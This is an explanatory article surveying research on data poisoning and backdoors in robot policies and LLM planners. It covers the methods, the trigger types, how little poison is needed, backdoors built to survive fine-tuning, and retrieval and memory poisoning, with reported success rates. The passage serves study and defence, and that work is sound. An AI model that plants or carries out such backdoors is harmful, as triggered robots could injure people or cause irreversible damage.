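# Poisoned and Backdoored Robot Policies: Can Embodied AI Agents Be Trusted?

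## What is a backdoored robot policy?

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses, and any instruction it has received, into what it does next. Engineers once wrote most policies by hand, but now they often train a neural network by adjusting its weights until it reproduces recorded performances of a task, known as demonstrations or episodes. Anyone who can tamper with those recordings, or with the finished network, can change how the robot behaves. Tampering with the recordings is called data poisoning, and it can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word in the instruction, an object in view, a posture of the robot's own arm or a sequence of events.

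Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, set two conditions for calling a policy backdoored. Its behaviour must shift towards the attacker's aim whenever the trigger is in view, and it must return to the intended behaviour whenever the trigger is absent. The second condition is the main reason backdoors are dangerous, because it means a backdoored robot can pass acceptance tests that would catch one that always misbehaves, and then be deployed.

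Embodied agents are AI systems whose outputs move a physical body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. *TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect backdoors while a robot runs, distinguishes attacks that make the task fail, attacks that redirect the robot to a goal the attacker chose, and attacks that cause a single wrong movement. Even a single wrong movement can be dangerous, as in the study's example of a robot that suddenly drops the knife it is holding.

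### From camera image to movement

A typical policy for a robot arm takes in camera images, readings of the arm's own joints and a written instruction such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs a short list of numbers. The attack benchmark in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses seven numbers for each movement: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far the gripper is open.

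Two designs are common. In the older one, a planner, often a large language model, writes a sequence of steps, and separate lower-level controllers carry them out. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives SayCan as an early case, along with Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a small robot program. The newer design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a single policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements directly. A VLA has a visual encoder that turns the image into features, a language-model backbone that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that outputs the movements as numbers. Some decoders predict these numbers the way a chatbot predicts its next word. OpenVLA, the open model used in most of the attack research, divides each number's range into 256 bins and predicts a bin. Other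 decoders, such as those in the π0 family, generate continuous values.

A backdoor can sit in either a planner or a vision-language-action model (VLA). Defenders can check a planner's output, by eye or with a program, before the robot moves, but a VLA turns pixels into motor commands with no readable step in between. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, lists backdoors under both planning, where the danger is a malicious plan, and action, where the danger is the harmful movement itself.

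Whichever design it has, the robot works in a loop. The policy receives an observation and returns a movement, the movement changes the scene, and the changed scene supplies the next observation. This closed-loop control lets a robot recover when a cup slips. For speed and smoothness, many VLAs predict an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy receives another observation. The policy in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), for instance, returns 50 movements at a time. A robot that executed 25 movements a second and used the whole chunk would move for two seconds based on a single observation.

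A trigger object that stays on the table appears in every new observation, so it keeps influencing the policy throughout the task. Once the robot starts a chunk of actions, the policy can't adjust those movements in response to what happens during the chunk. Until the next observation, neither the policy nor a monitor that checks only the policy's observations gets any new information.

### What training asks for

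Most VLAs learn by imitation. The training procedure adjusts the policy so that, given what the robot sensed and the instruction it had, the demonstrated movement becomes likely. Li, Yin and colleagues write the objective as a quantity to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$, $a_t$ is the demonstrated movement at step $t$ of an episode $T$ steps long, $o_{\le t}$ is everything sensed up to that step, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the demonstrations. If the policy gives the demonstrated movement a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that step is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Policies that output continuous values use a similar rule. *TrapVLA* (2026) gives a version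 in which the penalty is the distance between the predicted chunk and the demonstrated one.

This formula does not measure whether the demonstration was a good idea, so the data define what a policy trained this way should do. Those data come from many contributors. Li, Yin and colleagues describe one widely used collection, Open X-Embodiment, as about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot from 21 institutions.

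Now suppose an attacker slips in some altered episodes, in which the trigger is present and the recorded movements are the ones the attacker wants. The objective splits into two terms, which *AttackVLA* sets out like this:

$$\min_\theta \; -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_c}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_c \mid x_c)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_b \mid x_b)\right]$$

The set $D_c$ contains the clean episodes, $D_b$ contains the altered ones, and $x$ is an observation together with its instruction. The clean term trains the policy to behave normally, and the triggered term trains it to behave as the attacker wants. The training procedure optimizes both at once without distinguishing them. In a variant used by *BadVLA* (2025), an early attack on VLAs, the attacker controls the training itself, and the triggered term can make the correct movement unlikely without specifying a replacement.

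A network with enough capacity can learn both lessons because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of input, so the same input never calls for two different movements. The network can treat the trigger as one more fact about the situation, just as it already responds differently when the instruction names a bowl instead of a plate. A low penalty on the clean term means the policy behaves normally on clean inputs, which are the only inputs used in ordinary testing.

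Training doesn't always produce a backdoored policy that performs normally when the trigger is absent. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real-robot task, moving strawberries to a bowl, in which an unpoisoned policy succeeded in 26 of 30 runs and a backdoored one in 17, with no trigger present. On a second task, stacking blocks, the figures were 30 and 28. A buyer who had an unpoisoned policy for comparison might well notice the first gap.

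### The altered stop sign

Backdoor attacks predate robot foundation models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts it if it is accurate enough on a private test set. They trained three traffic-sign detectors on data in which some stop signs carried a small added sticker and the label "speed limit". The detectors' average accuracy on ordinary signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for one trained on clean data, so the customer would probably have accepted them. When the sticker was present, they labelled more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a note stuck to it, and a poisoned detector misclassified it with 95% confidence.

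Gu and colleagues explain why this works by comparing the backdoored model to two networks running side by side. One reads the sign and the other checks for the sticker, and a final stage overrides the first network whenever the second detects the sticker. The attacker cannot add a second network to the customer's design, but training can build the same arrangement into the weights of a single network. In the traffic-sign detector, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was there.

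A robot policy makes hundreds of decisions in a row, each affecting its next observation, whereas an image classifier makes one decision per image. A wrong label is also easy to define, but a robot can fail to put a cup on a plate in many ways. These differences make it harder to detect backdoors and to count how often an attack worked.

### What a backdoor is not

Backdoor poisoning can be confused with four other problems: poisoning that damages availability, evasion of a trained model, direct prompting attacks, and ordinary software backdoors. A defence against one may give no protection against another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, gives the first three separate entries from backdoor poisoning.

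Poisoning that only degrades performance is the crudest of these. Bad data make the policy worse in general, and a validation test shows it. A backdoor differs in that its damage depends on a trigger, however severe that damage is. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a study of a small open-source robot policy on a real arm, the success rate fell from about 50% to 6.7% when the instruction contained a trigger word. The arm kept moving in roughly the right direction but wasn't precise enough to finish. This was a backdoor, even though it looked like incompetence, because the policy performed as before without the word.

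Adversarial inputs target a model after training, without tampering with the model itself. The attacker searches for a change to the image or text, often a very small one, that causes an error. Gu and colleagues call these bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker depends on weaknesses the model already has, whereas someone planting a backdoor chooses the cue and trains the model to respond to it. The results in *AttackVLA* partly support this distinction. One adversarial patch made OpenVLA fail in every simulated run, but a second model, π0-fast, failed in only about a quarter of them. A backdoor trained into each model made both fail in nearly every run. Hardening a model against small image changes therefore does not ensure that it will resist a cue it has been trained to recognise.

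A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety rules. It needs no prior tampering and works through its meaning, for example by giving a false pretext or disguising a harmful request as a harmless one. A trigger word works through an association learned in training, so it need not mean anything relevant. It can be a polite adverb that a content filter would have no reason to block.

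An ordinary software backdoor is hidden access in a product's code. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by a group of security researchers, describes one in the Unitree Go1, a consumer robot dog. An undocumented remote-access service gave the manufacturer, and anyone else with the right key, complete control of the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for the same flaw, rates its severity as medium. Because the robot was on sale to the public, the case is more concrete than any laboratory demonstration. It was also easier to deal with, since investigators could find the service, owners could remove it, and the one known key no longer works. A backdoor in a policy consists of numbers spread among the millions or billions of others that make up the policy, so there is no line of code to delete. It also needs no key or network connection.

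### How to count a success

Judging an attack requires two figures, both measured over rollouts, which are complete runs in simulation or on hardware. The clean success rate is the share of rollouts without a trigger in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate is the share of rollouts with a trigger in which the attacker achieves their goal. Researchers define the attacker's success in several ways, and the definitions are not interchangeable.

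Fu and colleagues measure the fraction of a policy's clean success rate that is lost when the trigger is present. If a policy succeeds in 98 of 100 clean rollouts and 2 of 100 triggered ones, the score is (98 − 2)/98, or about 98%. They argue that this measure suits long tasks, in which many different failures would satisfy an attacker. Because the score is relative, however, it can hide how poorly a policy performs without the trigger. The strawberry robot went from 17 successes in 30 to 1 in 30, which gives (17 − 1)/17, or about 94%. That is close to the first policy's score, even though the robot already failed 13 times in 30 without the trigger.

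*BadVLA* uses a stricter formula, which compares the poisoned policy with an unpoisoned one and lowers the attack's score if poisoning has reduced clean success. If we assume that the unpoisoned strawberry policy would still have managed its usual 26 of 30 with the trigger object in view, the same robot scores (1 − 1/26) × (17/26), or about 63%, instead of 94%.

The simplest measure is the triggered failure rate, which Li and colleagues use in *AttackVLA* for attacks meant to stop a task. They warn that some of these failures are caused by the model itself rather than the attack. An untouched policy that fails half the time would show an "attack success" of 50%. For the small open-source policy above, the triggered failure rate is about 93%, while the relative loss is about 87%. Neither figure means much without the policy's clean success rate of 50%, which was low partly because of a 30-second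 time limit and modest hardware.

All of these measure how much performance the robot loses, so they can't distinguish one kind of failure from another. In the 98-to-2 example, the score is 98% whether the arm froze, dropped the cup, or carried it carefully to a place the attacker had chosen. Other studies therefore count only the triggered rollouts that reach a specific malicious goal. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tests navigating robots, counts the trials in which the robot performs the attacker's chosen manoeuvre after seeing the trigger. Attack success rates are usually lower under this stricter measure. In *AttackVLA*, backdoors meant only to make the task fail did so almost every time in simulation, while one meant to produce an exact sequence of movements did so in 58.4% of triggered rollouts, averaged over three models.

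Loss measures also don't capture harm that a robot causes while completing its task. A backdoored robot that put the cup on the plate but swept a glass off the table on the way would show no loss.

### What it means to trust the machine

Trust in a machine is justified reliance, given what someone can check about it and what happens if the check is wrong. It therefore depends on the use as well as the policy. It might be reasonable to let a VLA sort foam blocks behind a fence, but not to let the same VLA, with the same test record, hand scissors to a child. The available checks are often limited. Fu and colleagues point out that users cannot audit the pipelines that supply their VLAs, and, as the two-term objective shows, a backdoored policy can still have a good success rate on clean inputs.

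Mistakes in checking a robot's actions can be harder to undo than mistakes in checking a chatbot's text. A filter can block a harmful paragraph before anyone reads it, or a company can withdraw it afterwards. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues give the examples of a robot misapplying a surgical tool and a vehicle ignoring a pedestrian, actions that no one can undo.

Errors also accumulate, because a manipulation task can take hundreds of control steps and each small mistake changes the scene in which the policy makes its next decision. Even if mistakes were independent, a policy that was right 99.9% of the time at each step would complete 300 steps without a mistake only about 74% of the time. A backdoor can exploit this by pushing a trajectory slightly off course. *TMT* notes that each movement in a malicious run can look plausible on its own.

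Some physical decisions must be made within milliseconds, and a safety check that finishes after the gripper has opened is too late to prevent harm. Any defence that runs on the robot therefore has to fit its computation into the control loop on every run, including clean runs where the trigger never appears.

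## How could poison get in, and how little is enough?

Few organisations build a robot policy from scratch. Usually many people record demonstrations, and a lab pools them to train a general-purpose base model. A buyer downloads that model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on demonstrations of the buyer's own task. Someone then installs the result on a robot. Different people could tamper at each step, and the buyer sees the least of the earliest steps.

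### Shared demonstrations

An attacker can poison a shared dataset by contributing to it or by altering someone else's contribution. They need no access to the model, the training code or the robot that will run the policy.

The data supply chain can be long. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 labs into a collection of about a million demonstrations in a common format. Anyone who could alter one of those datasets beforehand, such as a lab member or someone with a stolen password, could have altered the collection. The original contributors were at least established research labs with reputations to protect, but the project page also invites further contributions through a form. Contributors must say where their data came from, provide it under a licence that permits commercial use, and confirm that they had any permission they needed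 from their institution. These answers help establish who may use the data, but not whether the recorded movements are correct.

LeRobot, a free robot-learning library from Hugging Face, is more open, because a hobbyist at home can contribute data as easily as a university can. Hugging Face is a company that hosts shared models and datasets. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, counted more than 16,000 openly shared datasets in the library's format by September 2025, from over 2,200 contributors. More than half of the datasets came from two models of robot arm that cost about €225 each. Based on the paper's figures, the datasets for those arms average only about 15 episodes each.

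Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) trained *SmolVLA*, a small VLA, on 481 of the community datasets, filtered by robot type, number of episodes, quality and frame coverage. A later collection, cited in *PDRVLA* (2026), has 791 datasets from 235 contributors. Filters like these can remove sloppy recordings, but a carefully made malicious recording may look usable.

The data are public, so buyers could inspect everything at this stage, but few will watch the SmolVLA collection's 10.6 million frames, which amount to roughly 100 hours of video at 30 frames a second.

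### The downloadable base model

The buyer of a base model gets a very large file of weights, a description and some benchmark scores. The model may have a backdoor because its makers unknowingly trained it on poisoned data. Training sets can be large. OpenVLA, for example, learned from 970,000 Open X-Embodiment episodes, according to the VLA safety survey by Li and colleagues. An insider, an intruder who takes over the publisher's account, or a stranger who uploads an altered copy under a plausible name could also tamper with the model itself. These attackers have much more power than a data contributor, because they can choose the training data and method and edit the weights directly.

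Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, tested whether a buyer can remove a backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data. The attacker in their test controls the base model before release but never sees the buyer's data. The researchers fine-tuned backdoored copies of OpenVLA on clean demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and scored the attacks with the formula from *BadVLA*, which penalises any loss of clean success. After this fine-tuning, a robot version of the BadNets attack scored only 7.8%, and *BadVLA*'s attack scored 31.7%.

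Zhou and colleagues also designed a backdoor to survive the buyer's fine-tuning, and it scored 95.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy completed 95.0% of its tasks, compared with 96.4% for an unpoisoned one. On a real robot arm, the backdoor scored 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for *BadVLA*. Clean fine-tuning therefore gives some protection against a careless attacker, but the buyer can't easily tell which kind of attacker they face.

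### Paid fine-tuning and the finished robot

Large models are expensive to train, so a buyer may pay a service to do the fine-tuning. A contractor who records the buyer's demonstrations could slip in bad episodes, which the service would unknowingly train on. Li and colleagues point out that this attacker needs no access to the full model. The service itself could also be dishonest. Like the hired trainer in *BadNets*, it controls the whole training process, so the buyer could check every one of their own episodes and still get back a backdoored policy. The buyer can see only how the policy performs on their tests.

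To tamper with a policy after delivery, an attacker needs access to the robot's storage, its updates or the computer that runs the policy. LeRobot's software, for example, lets a policy run on a more powerful computer separate from the robot. An owner can check that nobody has swapped the policy file by comparing its digital fingerprint with one the supplier published. This check can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the supplier published it.

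Someone also has to present the trigger, either by getting a word into the robot's instruction or by putting an object in front of its camera. That person need not be the one who poisoned the data, and if the word or object is common, they could do it by accident.

### Three poisoned episodes on a cheap arm

*!Imperio, smolVLA*, a July 2026 study by Stefan Bühler and Mark Schutera, tested how much a contributor could achieve with data alone, using one of the low-cost arms that LeRobot supports. An operator recorded 400 episodes in which the arm picked up a Lego brick from a random position and placed it on a black square. Bühler and Schutera used 320 episodes for training and kept 80 to measure how closely a policy's movements matched the operator's.

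They made the poisoned episodes by editing copies of clean ones, so the attack needed no extra recording. Each copy paired an instruction containing a trigger word with a fixed posture instead of the task's movements. They then fine-tuned SmolVLA three times, adding zero, one or three poisoned episodes to the 320 clean ones.

Each of the three policies did 120 test runs, 30 with a normal instruction and 90 with the trigger word at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction. A run counted as a success if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

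| Poisoned episodes added | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% (25 of 90) |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% (6 of 90) |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% (0 of 90) |

The result for three episodes is convincing. If the runs were independent, zero successes in 90 makes a true success rate above about 3% unlikely. The movements also changed as the attacker intended. On a scale where 1 is the closest match to the operator in any condition, the policy scored about 0.94 without the word and 0.17 with it, because the word made it produce the planted posture. The word worked in every position, even though it was always at the beginning in the poisoned episodes.

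About half of the single-episode fall mentioned earlier, from about 50% to 6.7%, happens without any poisoning, because the unpoisoned policy scored only 27.8% when its instruction contained the strange word. The fair comparison is between 27.8% and 6.7%, a loss of about three-quarters.

That gap is too big to be luck in the test runs alone, but it could partly be luck in training. The study trained only one policy on each dataset, and two policies trained on the same data can differ. The policy trained with one poisoned episode still matched the operator's movements at 0.94, so it hadn't learned the planted posture.

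Bühler and Schutera didn't test the poisoned policies with another unfamiliar word, so we can't tell how specific the backdoor is to the chosen trigger. They acknowledge that they tested only one word, one task, one model and one type of robot.

### A fixed share or a fixed number?

Three poisoned episodes among 323 is about 1%. Bühler and Schutera apply this share to the 22,900 community episodes used to train SmolVLA and estimate that an attacker would need to contribute about 230. The average dataset in that collection has 48 episodes, so 230 episodes would equal nearly five datasets.

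The estimate assumes that the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. They might instead need a fixed number of examples, however much clean data surrounds them. The two assumptions agree for a small dataset and diverge enormously for a large one:

| Clean training data | Poison needed at a fixed 1% share | Share if three episodes are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 320 episodes (the Lego task) | 3 | 0.9% |
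| 22,900 episodes (SmolVLA) | about 230 | 0.013% |
| 970,000 episodes (OpenVLA) | about 9,700 | 0.0003% |

Collecting more data is itself a defence if an attack's success depends on the share of training episodes that are poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned episodes instead, collecting more may increase the risk, because a bigger dataset usually has more contributors and any one of them could supply the few episodes required.

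The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionately more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same share each time, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

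The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the stage poisoned in the Lego study. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

This makes sense because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn its response to it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poison by clean data.

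More clean data can even help the attacker, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A copy of the original model trained on only those lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt included the name, and never otherwise.

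They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. If every example contains the name, training cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the task. The attack still needed enough poisoned examples. In a similar experiment, with the total amount of data unchanged, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 reduced the planted behaviour from 77.3% of responses to 7.7%.

The number 250 can't be carried over to robots, because a text document and a recording of an arm are very different units, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison, and whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages of training a commercial model. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

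The estimate of 230 episodes has another weakness. Shukor and colleagues found many of the community's task descriptions vague or missing, so they had another model write new ones from the original text and some of the video frames. This was meant to improve quality, but it might also have removed a strange word planted in an instruction as a trigger. It would not have changed a trigger in the images.

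### What robot studies say about quantity

For robots, it is still an open question whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned episodes matters. The Lego study kept the clean data fixed and changed only the amount of poison, so the share and the number rose together. Separating them would require repeating Souly and colleagues' experiment on robot data, with the same small number of poisoned episodes in datasets of very different sizes.

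*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation, but it shows that the kind of trigger matters as well as the amount of poison. Behavioural cloning is the kind of imitation training that most VLAs use. The researchers trained policies to drive a simulated racing car from images, choosing among five actions. To poison the data, they added a small patch to some images in which the demonstrator was accelerating. They left every recorded action unchanged, so someone checking the actions for mistakes would have found none.

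Poisoning 5% of the accelerating frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to make the policy accelerate 96% of the time when a brightly coloured patch was in view, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. The poisoned policy's average score in normal driving was 839, against 841 for the clean policy. A less conspicuous patch of random noise gave 80% control with the same amount of poison, and approached full control only when 20–25% of the accelerating frames, roughly a tenth of the dataset, were poisoned. The score for normal driving stayed high until more than 70% of the accelerating frames carried the patch.

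A high rate of control did not always lead to a crash. When Kalra and colleagues showed the coloured patch at 100 random moments in a drive, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does little harm. When they showed it at moments when another action was clearly right, the average fell to about −4,700. Their attacker could edit the whole dataset and spread the poison thinly across it, whereas a LeRobot contributor can normally add only their own recordings.

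The amount of poison needed also depends on what the attacker wants. A policy can easily learn to hold one posture or press the accelerator. Making a robot abandon its task and complete a different one is much harder, because the policy has to keep pursuing the new goal through many observations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation on four VLAs with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, counting a triggered run as a success only if the robot completed the attacker's task. Two earlier attacks, which mix poisoned episodes into ordinary training, succeeded in about 13% and 15.5% of triggered runs on average. Other attacks have used larger shares of poison. *State Backdoor* (2026), for example, used 10% and passed 90% success on SmolVLA.

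Huang and colleagues' own attack reached 78.2% with the same 1%, but it requires control of the fine-tuning itself. A dishonest training service would have that control, unlike someone who only uploads demonstrations.

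## What happens when the model that plans a robot's steps is backdoored?

In a robot with a separate planner, the controllers below it compute how to reach a cup and grip it without knocking anything over, but they don't check whether picking up the cup is a good idea.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026), a study of how to check robot plans, describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with harmless steps in between. A household robot needs to be able to pour, carry and serve. The harm comes from putting bleach in the cup and later using the same cup for coffee, so the controllers can do every step perfectly and still poison someone. Limits on the robot's motion wouldn't prevent this, because it can do every step slowly and gently.

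The simulated four-legged robot in *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) has the same division of labour. Its planner picks a point to walk to, and separate software checks the point, plots a path and sends the motion commands. The attacker poisons only the planner, training it to pick points that lead towards a cylinder standing in for a person. The rest of the software works as designed, so it takes the robot where the planner chose.

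### Three routes into a planner

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the founding study of these attacks, which they call BALD, in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*. Their attacker fine-tunes a language model for driving or housework on data that includes poisoned examples, then publishes it for others to download. People have good reason to download a fine-tuned model, since clean fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's rate of correct decisions on a highway-driving test from 68.8% to 100%.

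Once someone has installed the poisoned model, the attacker can activate it in three ways. The first is to put a trigger word into the planner's query, which in this study requires breaking into the running system. The second is to arrange a scene, for instance by leaving a particular object in the road, which requires no access to the system. The third exploits retrieval-augmented generation, which many planners use to look up similar past cases in a database and add them to the query. The attacker adds a few entries to the database that are true and sensible but contain the trigger word. When the robot meets a similar situation, the planner retrieves those entries and adds them to the query, along with the trigger word.

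Jiao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 on two driving tasks, and GPT-3.5 alone on a household task. An attack succeeded if the model made the attacker's chosen decision, such as accelerating towards an obstacle, or if the simulated household robot left a knife on a bed.

| Route | Highway simulator | Street scenes | Household simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the query | 100% | 100% | 100% |
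| Scene in the world | 74–100% | 36–86% | 85% |
| Text in the knowledge base | 95–100% | 35.5% | 100% |

The perfect scores for trigger words are less alarming for a car than for a robot that takes typed or spoken requests. An attacker who can rewrite the car's internal queries could already do plenty of harm without a backdoor, whereas anyone who can talk to the robot can supply a trigger word.

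Jiao and colleagues summarise the scene attack as succeeding in 65% to 90% of cases, but their detailed results range from 36% for PaLM 2 on street scenes to 100% for the same model on the highway. PaLM 2's backdoor also activated in 42% of highway scenes that only resembled the trigger. Without the trigger, the three backdoored models made the right highway decision 78% to 94% of the time, compared with 99% to 100% for cleanly fine-tuned models. In the household test, the trigger was any task in the kitchen, which covered six of the ten standard test tasks, so an owner would probably have found the knife on the first day.

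The 35.5% for the knowledge base is 11 of 31 street scenes. In those 11, the lookup returned a poisoned entry and the model made the attacker's choice every time. In the other 20, the lookup returned something else, so the trigger word never reached the model. On the highway, the poisoned entries described a rarer and more specific scene, and the lookup found them reliably. The attack therefore depends on how the database selects entries, which the defender controls. Adding clean examples to the same query was a less dependable defence. PaLM 2 mostly behaved normally with two clean examples, but GPT-3.5 still followed the poisoned entry almost every time with ten.

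A robot that keeps long-term memory has a similar weakness. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack on software agents, such as those that send emails, in which a planted memory does nothing until the user makes a request similar to one the attacker chose. Whether the agent then retrieves the memory depends partly on whether its memory system summarises, merges or deletes old entries. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues list memory poisoning among the risks for robots because a corrupted memory can cause the same unsafe behaviour repeatedly.

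Jiao and colleagues also tried deleting the ten oddest words from every query. This cut the word attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 100% to 24%, but it also lowered normal accuracy from 74% to 64% and made processing take nearly eight times as long. The scene attack contains no odd words, and its success rate fell only from 78% to 76%.

The backdoored models left a trace that a person could read. Before accelerating towards an object in the road, one produced text stating that the scene satisfied a "law" about that object, which exists only in the poisoned training data. Anyone reading the log would have good reason to be suspicious, but in a moving car they would not read it until after the crash.

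### Poisoning only the add-on

The attacker in BALD has to persuade someone to install a whole poisoned model. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that sends its requests to a large language model on a central server. An engineer adapts that model to a task such as kitchen work by training a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that goes before every request and steers the answer. Each robot has its own soft prompt, and the server's model never changes.

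The attacker poisons only the soft prompt, either by supplying its training data or by training it themselves. An audit of the server's model would not find the backdoor, because the attack leaves that model unchanged. The soft prompt would be hard to audit because its numbers don't correspond to words.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven models on household planning, and scored each triggered plan by how many of the attacker's steps it contained:

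$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\text{step } j \text{ appears in plan } i\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of triggered requests, $m$ is the number of steps in the attacker's plan, and the bracket is 1 if the step appears and 0 if it doesn't. In the main test the attacker's plan was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two steps would score two-thirds, even though a robot making a salad would start with the same two steps.

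This partial credit makes little difference because the scores ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Even if every incomplete plan lacked just one of the three steps, a score of 97.3% would mean about 92% of plans were complete. Without the trigger, the harmful steps almost never appeared.

When the researchers ran the plans in a household simulator, the poisoned planners also did ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones. Llama-2's average success rate across six tasks was 68.8% with a clean soft prompt and 70.7% with a poisoned one, but the rates for individual tasks changed much more. With the poisoned prompt, its success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. With this much variation, a buyer would struggle to tell poisoning from an unlucky training run.

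MuTRAP also tests whether unfamiliar words other than the trigger set off the backdoor, which the Lego study did not. The researchers trained planners with ten trigger words each. Random other words produced the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time when the triggers were chosen by hand, but the figure was 2.5% when they were chosen by optimisation. Typing nonsense into a planner is therefore an easy test that might expose a backdoor with hand-picked triggers, but passing it is little evidence that the planner has no backdoor with optimised ones.

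In the laboratory, Al Nahian and colleagues ran a poisoned planner on a robot arm mounted on a wheeled base. The table in front of it held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked the robot to serve an apple and included the trigger word, it put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and brought it to the toy hand. They report no success rate, so the demonstration shows that a real robot can carry out such a plan, but not how reliably.

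The models in BALD are now very old. MuTRAP tested newer ones, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 that write out their reasoning before answering. Those two had the lowest attack scores, but neither scored below 97.3%. None of MuTRAP's models was proprietary or had more than about 8 billion weights. Other studies of planners have used GPT-4o and open models of around 70 billion weights. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026. Greater capability doesn't obviously help, though, since a better model also learns more easily from poisoned data.

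### A knife on the counter

In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained planners to misbehave when they see a particular object, such as a knife. Objects are harder triggers to learn than words, because a word is always spelled the same way, while a knife looks different from every angle and a moving robot may see only the handle. The planners are vision-language models, which take in both camera images and text, and they choose one high-level action at a time based on the current view. In one simulator, seeing a knife makes the robot abandon its task, pick up the knife and put it on a sofa. In another, seeing a vase makes it drop the vase on the floor. Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the object ended up where the attacker wanted, and successful attacks took nine steps on average.

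Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples produced an imprecise backdoor. One model started the attack in 81.3% of the runs in which it had never seen the trigger object. Zhan and colleagues then added a second training stage, using pairs of scenes identical except for that object. After that, neither open model they tested started the attack without the trigger, and the attacks succeeded in 59% to 81% of triggered runs. They could train GPT-4o only with ordinary fine-tuning. Its attacks succeeded in 32% of triggered runs in one simulator and 56% in the other, with false triggers in 10% and 19.5% of clean runs.

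The backdoored open models completed only 18% to 34% of their normal tasks. Versions of the same models fine-tuned without the backdoor did slightly worse, so the backdoor didn't cause the low success rate. The backdoored models were far better at the attacker's task, probably because it was always the same. Nobody would rely on a household robot that fails two-thirds of its tasks, so BEAT is better evidence of how well a planner can learn an object trigger than of the danger from any robot on sale.

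When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger object, a knife, in places that never appeared in training, such as bathrooms and gardens, the backdoor still activated 92.3% of the time. A tester could therefore set it off without reproducing the attacker's exact scene, but would need to think of the right object.

### When the robot's own movements are the trigger

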